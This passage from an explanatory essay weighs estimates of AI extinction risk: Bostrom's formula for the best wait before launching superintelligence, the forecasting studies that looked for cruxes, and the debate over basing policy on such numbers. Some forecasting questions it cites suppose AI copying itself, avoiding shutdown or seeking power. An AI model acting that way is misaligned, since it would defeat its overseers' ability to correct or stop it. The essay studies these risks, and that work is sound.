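The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Many people who want a pause would eventually build superintelligence once it was safer, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Each year of waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. In the simplest version:

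Best wait = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400). If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The table applies the formula to a case where launching today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone.

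| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. More detailed versions of Bostrom's analysis allow for people caring less about the distant future and disliking gambles with their lives. In these versions, the best course is often to move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers will learn most from studying the real system. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

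The biggest objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone not yet born. In a footnote, he says one can read the probability of doom as the expected fraction of people who die. A 20% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 20% of people, although only the first could end humanity. Suppose a ten-year delay causes 620 million deaths (170,000 a day) and extinction would kill eight billion people. If only those lives count, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about eight percentage points. If extinction would also prevent 800 billion future lives and those count equally, a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

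In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom makes this objection and adds two others. The first is that most people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. The second is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong raised more problems. One pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Another asked why Bostrom treated other routes to long life, such as biotechnology, only as a variation on the main analysis. Several thought that considering only existing people had determined the answer in advance.

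Bostrom replied that the title specifies "existing people". He said this is not the moral view he would endorse all things considered, and that his earlier papers had taken the opposite approach. He thinks it is useful to work out the consequences of one view at a time. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far.

Bostrom is right that deaths from ageing belong in the baseline if AI could prevent them. But the case for developing AI quickly also requires that nothing else would prevent those deaths, and that human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

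### Looking for early signs

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, but an earlier event might change some minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's 2023 study, which looked for such events with 11 worried people and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the typical worried participant for 31. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or an irreversible collapse) by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

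Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Nor does disbelief in powerful AI, since both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The groups were fairly close on the chance of a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

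The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

A hypothetical example shows why even a good crux may narrow a disagreement so little. Suppose the crux is whether dangerous abilities appear. A worried expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% thinks there is a 90% chance that they will, and would move to 20.5% if they did and 15.5% if they did not. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% thinks there is a 20% chance that they will, and would move to 0.4% if they did and 0.05% if they did not. If the abilities appear, the sceptic's forecast more than triples,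 but the gap widens slightly, from 19.9 percentage points to 20.1. If they don't appear, the gap narrows to about 15.5 points. The worried expert already expected the abilities to appear, so only their absence would change that forecast much.

McCaslin and colleagues searched more systematically by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. The researchers scored each question by the share of uncertainty about extinction that its answer was expected to remove.

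| Question | Deadline | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's basic freedoms | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (the main technique behind modern AI) | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers must spend over $5 million trying to disable a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 1.59% |
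| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |
| The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | – | 0.28% |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty in place. The scores are also shaky because they come from only eight people who spent at most a minute on each question.

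An event can be evidence of a risk without being a cause of it, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require their links to be causal. For example, high revenue from deep learning might mean that AI is becoming powerful, which would be a reason to worry, but a tax that halved the revenue would not necessarily halve the risk.

None of these five questions was due by December 2026, and most questions from the 2023 project also have a 2030 deadline. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it happens. The 38 XPT questions that have resolved were not chosen for what they reveal about extinction. So nobody can yet check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

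### Whether governments should use these numbers

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can justify a probability with records of past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no theory from which to calculate its probability, so estimates rest only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a forecaster's record cannot show skill at judging such rare events.

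A forecaster could overstate every tiny risk a hundredfold and still win a tournament, because the usual scoring rule, the Brier score, barely penalizes such errors. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting the true chance gives the best average score. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 50% scores 0.01 worse than the best score on average. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% scores only about 0.0001 worse, even though the forecast is a hundred times too high.

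Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of probability estimates for catastrophes that have never happened. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that giving probabilities is better than writing "significant risk", because it communicates a best guess and makes disagreement more productive. This is a good reason for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for basing laws on them. Carlsmith's own estimate shifted to more than 10% within about a year of the report's first release.

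In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This precedent shows that institutions can use estimates for disasters that have not happened. It applies better to a cyberattack on a power grid than to extinction, because insurers have data on real terrorist attacks and could compare their estimates with later losses.

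Governments also can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate the risk, since spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is small. How precise the estimate must be depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and each of eight billion lives is valued at $2.2 million, the figure implied by AIRO's thresholds. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.0006%, so the sceptics at 0.12% and the worried group at 20% should both support it. If it costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 5.7%, so only the worried group should support it.

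This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that make sense across many estimates of the risk, although some of these policies would be wasteful if the risk were negligible. It also shifts much of the difficulty to estimating how much a policy would reduce the risk. With eight billion lives at stake, almost any cheap measure passes the test if it cuts the risk by a tenth, but nobody has a track record of estimating such reductions either.
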